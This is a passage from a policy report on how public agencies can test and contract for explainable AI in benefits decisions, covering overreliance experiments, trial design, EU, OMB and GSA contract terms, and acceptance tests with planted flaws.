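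The case for buying a readable model rests mainly on what claimants, auditors and courts can check, so these results do not undermine it. But they suggest that an agency should not assume that showing a caseworker all the weights helps her. The agency could instead have her enter her own view first, or have the screen warn her when a claim combines facts that were rare in the training data.

### Doctors and fraud analysts

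Professionals know their work better than online workers know apartment prices, so they may be better at spotting bad advice. But the evidence that explanations help them is weak. In one experiment described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the system's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. The heat map added about seven correct readings out of 875, a difference that was not statistically significant.

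The same review rated only eight of the studies it covered, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. One of them found that counterfactual explanations gave 118 people better understanding, trust and satisfaction than two kinds of attribution. But the participants were not doctors, and trust can rise while accuracy falls, as the first example showed.

Wrong advice can harm professionals' decisions too. *Can Vision-Enabled Large Language Models Interpret Selected Static Urologic Images?* reports that Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians a deliberately biased system, for example against elderly or obese patients, and the clinicians' accuracy fell significantly. A hospital that tested only an unbiased version of such a system would not learn how its staff respond to a biased one.

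The most relevant recent study for a benefits agency concerns fraud and credit. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) had 37 people, five of them professional fraud analysts, complete 3,735 case reviews. Each case came with a risk score and either no explanation or one of eight versions of Shapley values, which differed in what they substituted for absent inputs. Most of the researchers work for Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software.

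None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy, but three raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about half. One of these used average values as the reference case, another used conditional values, and the third used values from counterfactual cases. The abstract's claim that explanations "consistently increased decision confidence" is too strong, because one version had almost no effect on confidence.

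The finding on accuracy is also uncertain. If people were right 80% of the time without an explanation, the margin of error for the version with the highest estimated accuracy would run from about 77% to 87%, so the study does not rule out a useful improvement. It also did not measure overreliance directly. The researchers inferred the risk from a rise in confidence without a matching gain in accuracy.

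The study gives buyers a reason not to accept technical scores in place of a user trial. Shapley values with an all-zero reference did best on one test that removes inputs in order of importance, but people rated them as unusually confusing. People found the version that treats all absent inputs as independent the clearest, although it can involve running the model on very unrealistic cases. They were less confident when explanations concentrated on fewer inputs, although many designers assume that short explanations are easier to use.

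### Making an answer cheaper to check

Explanations have reduced overreliance in some experiments. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. An explanation should therefore help when it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone, but people have little reason to use one that takes as much effort to read as the task itself.

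They tested this with 731 online participants, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated system suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time in most of the experiments. In some versions it also highlighted its path to the exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

| What the researchers changed | Effect on overreliance |
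|---|---|
| Added a highlighted path to a small maze | No clear change |
| Added a highlighted path to a medium maze | No clear change |
| Added a highlighted path to a large maze | Fell |
| Described the path in words instead of highlighting it | Rose |
| Paid 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct answer | Fell |

In the large mazes, the highlighted path also made people more accurate. The description in words, such as "left, up, right", contained the same information but was tedious to follow. People who received it accepted about as many wrong answers as people with no explanation.

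The effect of the payment fits a simple calculation. If a system is wrong one time in five and a check always reveals the mistake, each check is worth an average of 10 cents with the larger bonus and 0.2 cents with the smaller one. People also have less reason to check a more accurate system. If only 5% of outputs are wrong, a caseworker has to check 20 claims on average to find one mistake, and she may stop checking if her manager counts only the number of claims she completes.

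This account explains some of the earlier disappointing results. Reading a beer review took about 17 seconds, so highlighting words in it could save little effort. The account explains less well why people accepted more wrong answers with explanations than without them. The likely reason is that an argument for an answer can persuade people in a way that a list of turns does not. An explanation may therefore make an answer both easier to check and more convincing, and a trial has to measure which effect is stronger.

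The maze results also depend on explanations that most systems cannot offer. In one version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer. Together they had about 45 chances to make a mistake, too few to rule out an error rate of several per cent. More importantly, software that can detect an illegal step can reject the answer without showing it to anyone. An agency can likewise automatically block outputs that contradict a rule or a record.

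An unbroken path from the start to an exit is also complete proof that the answer is right, whereas a feature attribution doesn't prove that a claim was decided correctly. The caseworker who reviewed the refused claim would have got far more help from a link to the bank statement that showed the savings, with the legal limit beside it. The link would be useful even if the model had never processed the statement, because the statement is evidence about the claim and not an explanation of the score.

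Even a link of this kind can mislead. A checker can see the error in a wrong path through the maze, even if every other step looks plausible, but in a benefits file every fact on the screen can be true and the conclusion still false, as it would be if the savings belonged to the woman's mother. A display meant to make checking easier should therefore also link to evidence in the claimant's favour and name any missing facts.

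### Who took part in the experiments

The experiments by Bansal, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and Vasconcelos and their colleagues all used paid online participants, who had no professional training for the task and whose mistakes could harm nobody. It is hard to say which way this biases the results. Caseworkers may check more carefully than these participants because they know the benefit rules and have to answer for their decisions, or less carefully because they have long queues of claims and may use the same system every day for years.

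The studies of neurosurgeons and fraud analysts come closer to professional work, but they took place in controlled settings. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues note that their experiment could not measure longer-term learning or changes in an institution's habits. Their participants became faster as they reviewed more cases, but their accuracy did not measurably improve.

Rajiv (2023), in *Elucidating a 'black-box' transcends explaining the algorithm*, interviewed 16 managers, data scientists and subject experts at two Dutch national agencies. Many AI systems there worked, but the wider organisation never adopted them, and some of the obstacles had little to do with explanations. Rajiv did not measure whether explanations improved decisions, and left out the people affected by those decisions, mainly because they were hard to identify and reach.

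*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* points out that earlier studies of physicians using these models mostly assessed whether the models' diagnoses were correct, and neglected how the explanations influenced the physicians. An agency buying a language model that gives written reasons should not treat a high score on test questions as evidence that its caseworkers will use those reasons well.

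### A trial an agency can run

An agency can run its own trial on closed claims, where a wrong decision affects nobody. The participants should be both new and experienced caseworkers who will use the system. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small simulation in breast imaging, found that radiologists' level of training had a marked protective effect, so results from senior staff may be too optimistic for recruits.

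The agency first needs to know the right answer for each claim. Two experienced officials should independently decide each claim using the full file, including anything that came to light later, without seeing the score. If they disagree, the agency should leave that claim out of the accuracy figures. The agency should not use the original caseworker's decision as the right answer, because it may have been wrong or biased.

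Each caseworker then judges 100 claims, 25 on each of four screens:

| What the caseworker sees | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|
| The claim file | How well she decides without the system |
| The file, the score and the system's confidence | What the system adds |
| The same, with the vendor's explanation | What the explanation adds |
| The file, score and confidence, with links to the main evidence | Whether easier checking helps more |

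The screen without the system is necessary because people sometimes reach the same wrong answer as the system on their own. With only two possible answers, a caseworker who guessed at random would agree with about half of the wrong outputs. The second screen, which shows the system's confidence, is the fairest comparison for the explanation because confidence is easy to show and was enough to produce the gains that Bansal and colleagues found.

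The agency should divide the claims into four sets of 25 and rotate them, so that each set appears on every screen for different caseworkers and nobody judges the same claim twice. It should also vary the order of the screens. Otherwise, an explanation could look helpful because it came with easier claims or because caseworkers saw it after they had practised on other screens.

Each set should contain four claims that the system wrongly flags and four that it wrongly clears. Most of these should be mistakes the model really made, shown with the explanations the software produces for them. Invented mistakes may be too obvious, or their explanations may reveal them in a way that the real software's explanations would not.

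The agency should also include a few outputs from a deliberately biased version of the model, for example one that raises the scores of non-nationals. The vendor can train this version for the trial and run the usual explanation software on it. If caseworkers accept its wrong flags as readily as the others, the agency cannot rely on human review to catch this kind of discrimination.

Staff should know beforehand that some outputs will be wrong, but not which ones or how many. They should work at their normal pace and get no feedback until the end. The agency should promise not to use the results to assess individual caseworkers, who might otherwise check far more carefully than usual. Some caseworkers may still become suspicious because about a third of the outputs are wrong, so the trial will probably understate overreliance in daily work.

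The 48 caseworkers make 384 decisions on wrong outputs with each screen. Suppose they accept 40% of wrong outputs when they see the score and confidence, and 50% when they also see the explanation. If the decisions were independent, a trial of this size would detect the difference about 80% of the time. Decisions by the same person or about the same claim tend to be similar, so a statistician should allow for this and may ask for more participants. A trial with ten caseworkers could miss even a large effect.

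The main results are the share of correct outputs and the share of wrong outputs that caseworkers accept on each screen. The agency can put these into the formula for the change in accuracy, using the error rate it expects in live use instead of the much higher one in the trial. It should also compare the results by claimant group and record how long each decision takes. Ratings of trust, clarity and confidence can help to explain the results, but the agency should decide in advance that high ratings will not count as success.

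Claimants need a separate test because they use explanations to decide whether to contest a decision. The agency could ask people who have claimed benefits to each read an invented file and the letter that goes with it. Half of the files would contain one wrong record that changed the outcome. A good letter should help people find the wrong record without leading many others to contest a correct decision. The agency can compare the vendor's explanation with a letter that just lists the recorded facts, the rule and the reason for the refusal.

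If the explanation does well, the agency can introduce it to a random group of caseworkers and have independent officials decide a sample of their live claims again. The agency should never plant wrong outputs in live claims. This stage can show whether caseworkers' habits change over several months, but it measures overreliance slowly. If 5% of live outputs are wrong, the agency would have to recheck about 7,700 claims for each screen to find as many wrong outputs as the trial contains.

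An explanation that doesn't help caseworkers in tests may still be useful to other people. The agency can remove it from caseworkers' screens and keep it for data scientists looking for faults, or for claimants who are entitled to know how the system used their data.

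## Writing and enforcing the requirement on the vendor

An agency can run the tests and trials described so far only if its contract gives it the right to. It needs the vendor's explanation software, a way to run altered claims through the system and, for some tests, a specially trained version of the model. If the contract's only term on explanations is "the system shall be explainable", the agency has no right to any of these and could not enforce the term itself.

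Suppose the vendor of the benefits score signs such a contract and delivers a bar chart of SHAP values with each score. The agency finds that the chart misleads claimants and alleges a breach, and the vendor replies that the chart explains the score. To win, the agency would have to prove a breach, but the term doesn't define what would count as one. It specifies no purpose or recipient, so a chart that helps only data scientists would satisfy it. It specifies no method, so the vendor may use any of the calculations that gave three different main reasons for one invented score. It sets no pass mark, so a main reason that changes in every second rerun is arguably good enough. If the contract had instead required an answer within two seconds, either side could settle the dispute by timing the system.

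### When an interested party picks the explanation

Leaving these choices open is worse than leaving them to chance, according to *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022). The paper distinguishes cooperative contexts, such as developers looking for faults in their own model, from adversarial ones, such as a refused loan. Developers want the most informative explanation they can get. But a lender knows that the applicant may contest the refusal, so it has a reason to prefer an explanation that gives her little help in doing so.

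The lender also chooses the explanation method, the settings, the reference data and the model itself. On the German credit data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for every applicant. For a typical applicant about whom a gradient boosting machine and a logistic regression agreed, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for the first model also worked for the second. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each model.

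Each of these choices is defensible, so the lender can pick a convenient explanation without falsifying anything. Researchers have also shown that a dishonest provider can make a discriminatory model's explanations look harmless.

Bordt and colleagues also doubt that such explanations deserve trust. People come to trust an expert whose explanations repeatedly pass checks, and the expert has a reputation to lose. A claimant usually gets one letter and has no way to check it. An agency is better placed to check explanations, because its contract with the vendor lasts for years and can require them to be tested.

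The paper treats the developer and the user of a system as one party because their interests usually align, but in a public purchase they align only partly. The vendor wants to be paid and the agency wants to know whether the product works, but both may prefer to send claimants reasons that are hard to dispute. The contract should therefore specify, before anyone sees the claims, what question each explanation must answer, so that neither the vendor nor the agency can choose it later.

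Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can run the model should ignore the explanations and test the model directly, for example by comparing error rates between groups. This is good advice for finding discrimination, and Amsterdam found the bias in Smart Check this way. But they go too far in calling the explanations useless once an examiner has this access, because the agency still has to tell claimants how it selected them, and someone has to check that what it tells them is true.

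If a contract fixes the method, the reference case and the treatment of absent inputs, every attribution has a right answer that a tester can recalculate. Without those terms, no single explanation is the correct one, so an examiner can check little beyond consistency, as Bordt and colleagues argue. The vendor's choice of model is harder to control. Bordt and colleagues point out that an examiner can hardly prove a design was inappropriate if it predicts well. As with rule lists, the agency could ask to choose among the models that performed about as well.

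### The EU model clauses

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) is a voluntary template that public bodies can attach to their contracts. The Commission describes it as a working document that does not reflect its official position.

Article 6 of the template largely repeats the AI Act's duty to make a system transparent enough for the buyer to interpret its output. The supplier must also carry out the measures described in Annex E before delivery, but that annex contains only an instruction for the buyer to describe them. If an agency leaves it blank, the contract requires the system to be explainable without specifying any measures the supplier must take.

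Albert Sanchez-Graells, a scholar of procurement law, has criticised attempts to regulate AI through contracts for leaving public buyers to set standards they often lack the expertise to set. Annex E is a good example of this problem. The Commission could have supplied worked examples for a benefits score, an X-ray reader and a chatbot, even if no single text would suit all three.

Article 14 is much stronger, but it is optional. When the agency asks, the supplier must help it explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements, the same terms the AI Act uses for its right to an explanation. The supplier must also provide the information needed to explain how the system produced a particular output and to let the people affected verify this. The agency may pass that information on to them where necessary. Another optional paragraph extends the duty to the source code,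 the datasets and the reasons for choosing the model and its parameters.

A term like this would have helped the Houston teachers a great deal, because they could not reproduce their scores. It would help less with a model like Rotterdam's, because a claimant could have the code and still not know why she was selected. Article 14 also sets no standard for the explanation itself, so the agency would again have trouble proving that an explanation was too inaccurate.

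Other parts of the template can fill that gap. Article 2 requires the supplier to test the system before delivery against metrics and thresholds defined in advance. The only annex for required performance levels concerns accuracy, but an agency can still write pass marks for explanations into Annex E. Article 20 lets the agency, or an independent auditor it appoints, audit the supplier once a year and publish the conclusions. If the supplier doesn't fix defects within a reasonable period set by the agency, it is in default. The agency pays for the auditor. It also pays the supplier's reasonable costs, unless the audit finds that the supplier failed to meet its obligations.

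The agency may also audit after a "Substantial Modification", but the template defines this as a change that the supplier's original assessment did not foresee or plan. A vendor that announced monthly retraining at the start could argue that no retrained model counts as a substantial modification. It could then replace the model about a dozen times between annual audits, and each new model might give different reasons for the same score.

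### The American memorandum on buying AI

OMB's memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), contains the main rules for US federal agencies buying AI. This companion to the memorandum on using AI is weak on explanations but strong on testing.

Agencies are only "encouraged, where appropriate" to prioritise documentation that helps with transparency and explainability. A footnote defines explainability as an agency's ability to provide "evidence or reasons for system output", but does not require that those reasons be the ones that produced the output. A paragraph that a language model wrote after making its recommendation could therefore qualify, even if it had little to do with the recommendation.

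The rules on testing are firmer. Contracts must let the agency monitor and evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter. For independent evaluations, the agency must use test data it has defined itself, as similar as possible to the data in live use. The vendor should not have access to the test data, and must provide the access and time needed for the evaluation. If the agency lets the vendor do the testing, it must monitor the work closely and, if practicable, get results detailed enough for someone else to reproduce. The contract must not stop the agency from sharing the vendor's test methods and results internally.

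OMB wrote these rules to check performance and risk, and they do not mention testing explanations. But an agency that already has hidden test data and access to the system needs little more to test explanations. The memorandum also encourages agencies to require vendors to meet performance standards before deploying a new version, or to return to the old version if the new one fails. An agency could include the accuracy of explanations in those standards.

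### The GSA clause, from its March draft to the final version

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, has written a standard contract clause on AI. It circulated a draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, in March 2026 and a narrower one for public comment in June. On 28 September it issued the final clause, which has been in force since 19 October. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the clause is a deviation from GSA's regulations, so it remains policy until GSA withdraws it or makes a formal rule.

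The table compares the March draft with the final clause as FedScoop, MeriTalk and Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) describe it.

| Subject | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | All AI systems | Language-model systems |
| Human oversight | "A means" to implement it | "Commercially reasonable means" to implement it |
| Account of the processing | Summary of intermediate steps and decision points, with the rationale for switching between models | Summary of the steps the system records |
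| Government testing | Automated, with the government's own benchmarks | Automated, on factors the government chooses |
| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Vendor's liability for decommissioning | Reasonable costs, for breaking certain principles on bias | At most 25% of the order |

The change in coverage matters most for a benefits agency. According to Mondaq (2026), the final clause applies only when the government is buying a system in which a language model is a material feature, and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. The March draft would have covered a gradient boosting machine like Rotterdam's or a readable model like Amsterdam's, but the final clause does not. A federal agency buying either kind of model has to rely on M-25-22 and contract terms it drafts itself.

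The clause's main provision on explanation concerns the intermediate steps a covered system takes, such as searches, reasoning and actions. The system must make a summary of the steps it records available in its user interface, if it has one, and through a programming interface and an audit trail. According to MeriTalk, the clause expressly excludes explanations of the model's internal reasoning from this requirement.

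This limit is sensible because a language model's account of its own reasoning can omit whatever changed the result. A duty to explain internal reasoning would mostly have produced more text that nobody can verify. However, an official can test a recorded step, for example by removing a document that the system opened and running the claim again.

The provision covers only the steps that the system records, so a system that records little may have little to summarise. The agency should therefore list the events that the system must record, including every search, every document opened and every calculation sent to another program. It should also require ordinary software to write the record and keep it in full, because a summary written by a language model could leave out a step that mattered.

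The right to test could also cover explanations. FedScoop quotes the clause as allowing automated assessments of bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government". An agency could reasonably name the accuracy of the system's stated reasons as one of those factors. According to FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, contractors must also supply certain documentation and testing methods on request, but these concern political and other bias, so they may reveal nothing about explanations. In the March draft, the duty to document a system's decision-making logic covered only documents that the vendor already had.

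The contractor must give the agency 30 days' written notice before making a material change, such as adding or replacing a language model. It must report any change that materially worsens bias, safety or accuracy within seven days. If a third-party provider withdraws a model, the contractor must tell the agency within five business days of learning this. Thirty days is enough time for the agency to rerun an automated test before a change takes effect, but probably not to repeat a trial with caseworkers.

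### What vendors object to

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. FedScoop's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* describes the main complaints. Microsoft said the terms would require re-engineering and expense, and might deter companies from selling commercial AI to the government. PSC, an association of government contractors, asked for a phased timetable and lighter compliance burdens (PSC, 2026).

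The complaint about cost is fair for small contracts. Suppose a full test of the explanations costs £60,000, mostly in staff time. That adds 3% to a £2 million contract but 60% to one worth £100,000, and a small vendor is more likely to bid for the smaller contract. The agency can pay for the test itself, share the results with other agencies that buy the same version, and require only the tests that match its purposes. It should not drop the tests because the contract is cheap, since a cheap system can select as many claimants as an expensive one.

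Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* reports that the June draft exempted trade secrets from the duty to provide documentation. An agency can accept much secrecy about code if it has the right to run the system, because most of the tests need only inputs, outputs and explanations. Testing with a planted flaw also requires the vendor's training software, but a tester bound by confidentiality can use it in a secure environment without taking a copy. The agency can't accept secrecy about an explanation's method, settings or reference case, because readers need these to know what the explanation means. It also can't promise to withhold everything the vendor marks as confidential, because a court or regulator may order it to disclose what a claimant needs.

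The hardest objection is that many contractors build products around another company's language model, which they do not control. Palantir called it irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for how a third party's system behaves. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement said that contractors in this position cannot "compel the level of intermediate-step disclosure the proposed clause requires". Nvidia warned that developers who publish their models for anyone to download have no contract with the government and could not meet obligations passed down to them.

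GSA made some concessions in the final clause, which passes duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data and exempts fully open models from the rules on foreign control. But Legal 500 advises that the contractor remains responsible even when it does not control the model.

For a high-stakes decision, the contractor should be responsible for meeting the requirement, because it chose the model and can negotiate with the developer, while the claimant can do neither. However, if the developer does not let anyone retrain the model or keep an old version running, the contractor cannot run the tests that depend on this, whatever the penalty. The agency then has to give the model a task that does not need those tests, such as finding figures in documents for a caseworker to check.

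Strict terms can also reduce the agency's choice of products. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, warned that some providers might keep their most capable products off GSA contracts. This would be a loss for an agency that needs a language model. It would matter less to an agency that needs a score calculated from benefit records, because a readable model may do about as well and more vendors could build one.

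### Drafting the requirement

The draft below is for the benefits score. It has two purposes, telling claimants which recorded facts led to their selection and helping data scientists to find inputs the model should not be using. Each purpose needs its own explanation. The draft for claimants reads:

> For each claim selected for review, the supplier's software shall list every recorded fact that would have kept the score below the threshold if that fact alone had been changed to the value in Schedule 1. If there is no such fact, the software shall list every pair of facts that would have kept the score below the threshold if both had been changed to their values in Schedule 1.

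Because the software must list every such fact, neither the vendor nor the agency can pick the least embarrassing one. The agency writes Schedule 1, which sets the comparison value for each input, such as no missed reports, before it sees any bids. With 15 inputs, trying every fact takes 15 runs and trying every pair takes another 105. Doing this for Rotterdam's 315 inputs would be much harder, which is another disadvantage of buying a model that large.

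The agency can publish the schedule and print its comparison values in the letter. It should print the legal ground for any later refusal separately.

Data scientists need an attribution, so the contract must settle how the software calculates it:

> The software shall calculate Shapley values for the score to which the threshold is applied. The agency shall draw 1,000 reference claims at random from the previous year. The software shall take the values of absent inputs from these claims, without matching them to the claimant. The supplier shall not change these settings without the agency's written consent.

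This is the marginal version of Shapley values, which gives no credit to an input that the model ignores. It suits a data scientist who is looking for misused inputs and does not want false alarms about unused ones. The agency draws the reference claims itself because the choice of claims affects the result. An agency with a different purpose would write this term differently but would need to settle the same points.

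The right to test comes next:

> While the system is in use, the agency and any tester it appoints may run real or invented claims through the model and its explanation software, and may publish the results. For each acceptance test, the supplier shall let the tester use its training software, in an environment the agency controls, to train up to 40 more models.

The agency, or a tester with no stake in the sale, should design the tests and run them on claims the vendor has never seen. Otherwise the vendor could tune its software to the tests. The right to publish the results goes further than the American memorandum, which protects only disclosure within the agency. Without that right, another agency might pay to discover the same fault.

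For updates, the draft avoids the gap in the EU template by covering planned changes too:

> Any change to the model, its inputs, the explanation software or its settings creates a new version. The supplier shall not use a new version on live claims until it has passed the acceptance test. The supplier shall keep every earlier version in working order until the last possible appeal about its outputs has ended.

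A vendor may fairly object to repeating every test after a minor correction. The contract can require the quick automated tests after each change, and the planted-flaw tests only after a change to the model, its inputs or the explanation method. If a fault needs an urgent repair, the vendor can restore the last version that passed while it prepares a new one. The agency normally sets the threshold, and changing it changes which facts belong in the letters, so the agency should check a sample of letters before using a new threshold.

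Finally, the contract needs consequences that follow a failure without a fresh negotiation:

> The agency shall hold back 20% of the price until the system passes. If a version fails, the supplier may submit it once more within 60 days, and the agency shall test it with new material. If it fails again, the agency may end the contract without paying the 20%. If any letter sent to a claimant proves false, the supplier shall recheck every letter that version produced and pay for the corrections.

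The 20% and the 60 days are invented, and a lawyer would adjust both. The limit on attempts is important because a poor product can pass by luck if the vendor is allowed enough tries.

The last sentence of the draft is for people already harmed by a false letter. Suppose an official checks a random sample of 300 letters out of 40,000 and finds one false. The true rate could be as high as about 1.6%, or some 630 letters. The sample doesn't show which of the other letters are false, so the vendor has to rerun every claim. The agency should then give everyone who received a false letter more time to appeal.

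### An acceptance test that a stable explanation fails

An acceptance test is a test the system must pass before the agency uses or pays for it, with the pass mark fixed in the contract. The pass marks and results below are invented to show how such a test works, and no standards body has endorsed the pass marks.

The tester uses 300 past claims to check stability and the letters. For the planted flaws, she trains 40 models that take the colour of the claim form as an input. She links the colour to errors in the training data of 20 of them. She confirms that changing the colour moves the scores of those 20 more than changing any other input, and barely moves the scores of the other 20. She counts a model's explanations as naming the colour if it is among the three inputs with the largest average attributions.

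| Test | Pass mark | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same main reason when rerun with a new seed | At least 285 of 300 claims | 294 | Pass |
| Same main reason after adding £1 to income | At least 285 of 300 claims | 291 | Pass |
| Letter is true when an official reruns the claim | All 300 letters | 300 | Pass |
| Explanations name the field when the model relies on it | At least 16 of 20 models | 11 | Fail |
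| Explanations name the field when the model ignores it | At most 3 of 20 models | 1 | Pass |

The explanations are stable. With 294 matches out of 300, the tester can be 95% confident that the true match rate is above about 96%. But the explanations missed the most influential input in nine of the 20 models that relied on it. A data scientist who depended on these explanations would overlook a serious fault nearly half the time.

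These results are compatible because an explanation can easily be stable without being right. Software that printed the same three reasons for every claim would always pass both stability tests, but it would fail the test with planted flaws because the right answer there depends on what the model has learned.

The contract should require the system to pass every test. Otherwise, the vendor might point out that the system passed four tests out of five, or that its success rates of 98%, 97%, 100%, 55% and 95% average 89%. An average lets a high score on an easy test make up for a failure that matters.

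The agency also has to allow for chance when it sets pass marks. Suppose it wants explanations that find 90% of planted flaws, and it tests each product on 20 flaws. If the pass mark is 18, a product that meets the 90% standard will fail about a third of the time. If the pass mark is 16, that product will pass 96% of the time, while one that finds only 55% of flaws will pass about 2% of the time.

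A product that finds 70% of flaws is harder to exclude. It has a 24% chance of passing on a single attempt, a 42% chance of passing at least once in the two attempts the draft allows, and a 74% chance in five. An agency that finds 42% too high can test more models or require a higher share of correct answers on the second attempt.

The agency can withhold the payment even though the failure does not show what went wrong in the software. Finding and repairing the fault is the vendor's job. For the second attempt, the tester should plant different fields, so that the vendor cannot pass by making the software look for the old ones.

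The draft treats the two purposes separately, so the agency could accept the letters and reject the attributions. The letters do not depend on the attributions, and the official confirmed the letters by rerunning the model. The agency would then pay less and look for faults as Bordt and colleagues recommend, by running the model on pairs of claims that differ in one fact and comparing error rates between groups. It should have these checks in place before the system scores live claims. A senior official should sign and publish any decision to drop a requirement, because the staff delivering the project will be under pressure to overlook a failed test.

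This test covers only claimants' letters and data scientists' attributions. If the vendor also sells the explanation as help for caseworkers, the contract needs a pass mark for that purpose. It could require that caseworkers accept no more wrong outputs with the explanation than with the score and confidence alone.

### When to refuse the purchase

An agency should not award a contract for a high-stakes decision to a vendor that won't let it run altered claims through the version in use. Without this access, nobody outside the company can check even the simplest letter, and the agency has to take the vendor's word that it meets every other term. A demonstration on claims the vendor has chosen does not replace this access.

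The agency should also refuse if the law entitles claimants to an account of what the system actually applied and the vendor cannot help produce one. A contract can make the vendor compensate the agency for losing in court, but the claimant would still not have her explanation.

Some products are acceptable for one task but not for another. If a language model's developer can replace it at a few weeks' notice and keeps no old versions, the agency should not use it to select claims, because the version that selected a claimant may be gone by the time she appeals. The agency could still use the model to find the balance in a bank statement, because the statement remains available for anyone to check the answer against. A hospital might buy an image reader whose heat maps failed every test, provided that the hospital switches off the heat maps, validates the results and confirms them with a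 biopsy.

Passing the acceptance test is not enough reason to buy an opaque model if a readable one finds nearly as many overpayments. Even strict terms leave the vendor some freedom in how it builds an opaque model. Bordt and colleagues argue that if the public will not allow this freedom, it has to forbid such models and use readable or otherwise constrained ones. They expect readable models to be harder to manipulate, but in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested this between parties with opposing interests. A readable model therefore needs an acceptance test too, although its formula makes the results easier to check.

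An agency can refuse a system most easily before it signs the contract. OMB requires federal agencies to test vendors' systems, as far as practicable, while they evaluate the bids. An agency that runs its acceptance test then can compare vendors on the results and still reject them all. Later, it will have trained its staff and spent much of its budget, and stopping will look like waste. Amsterdam had a clear ground for stopping Smart Check even at that later stage, because it had made freedom from bias in live use a condition of success.
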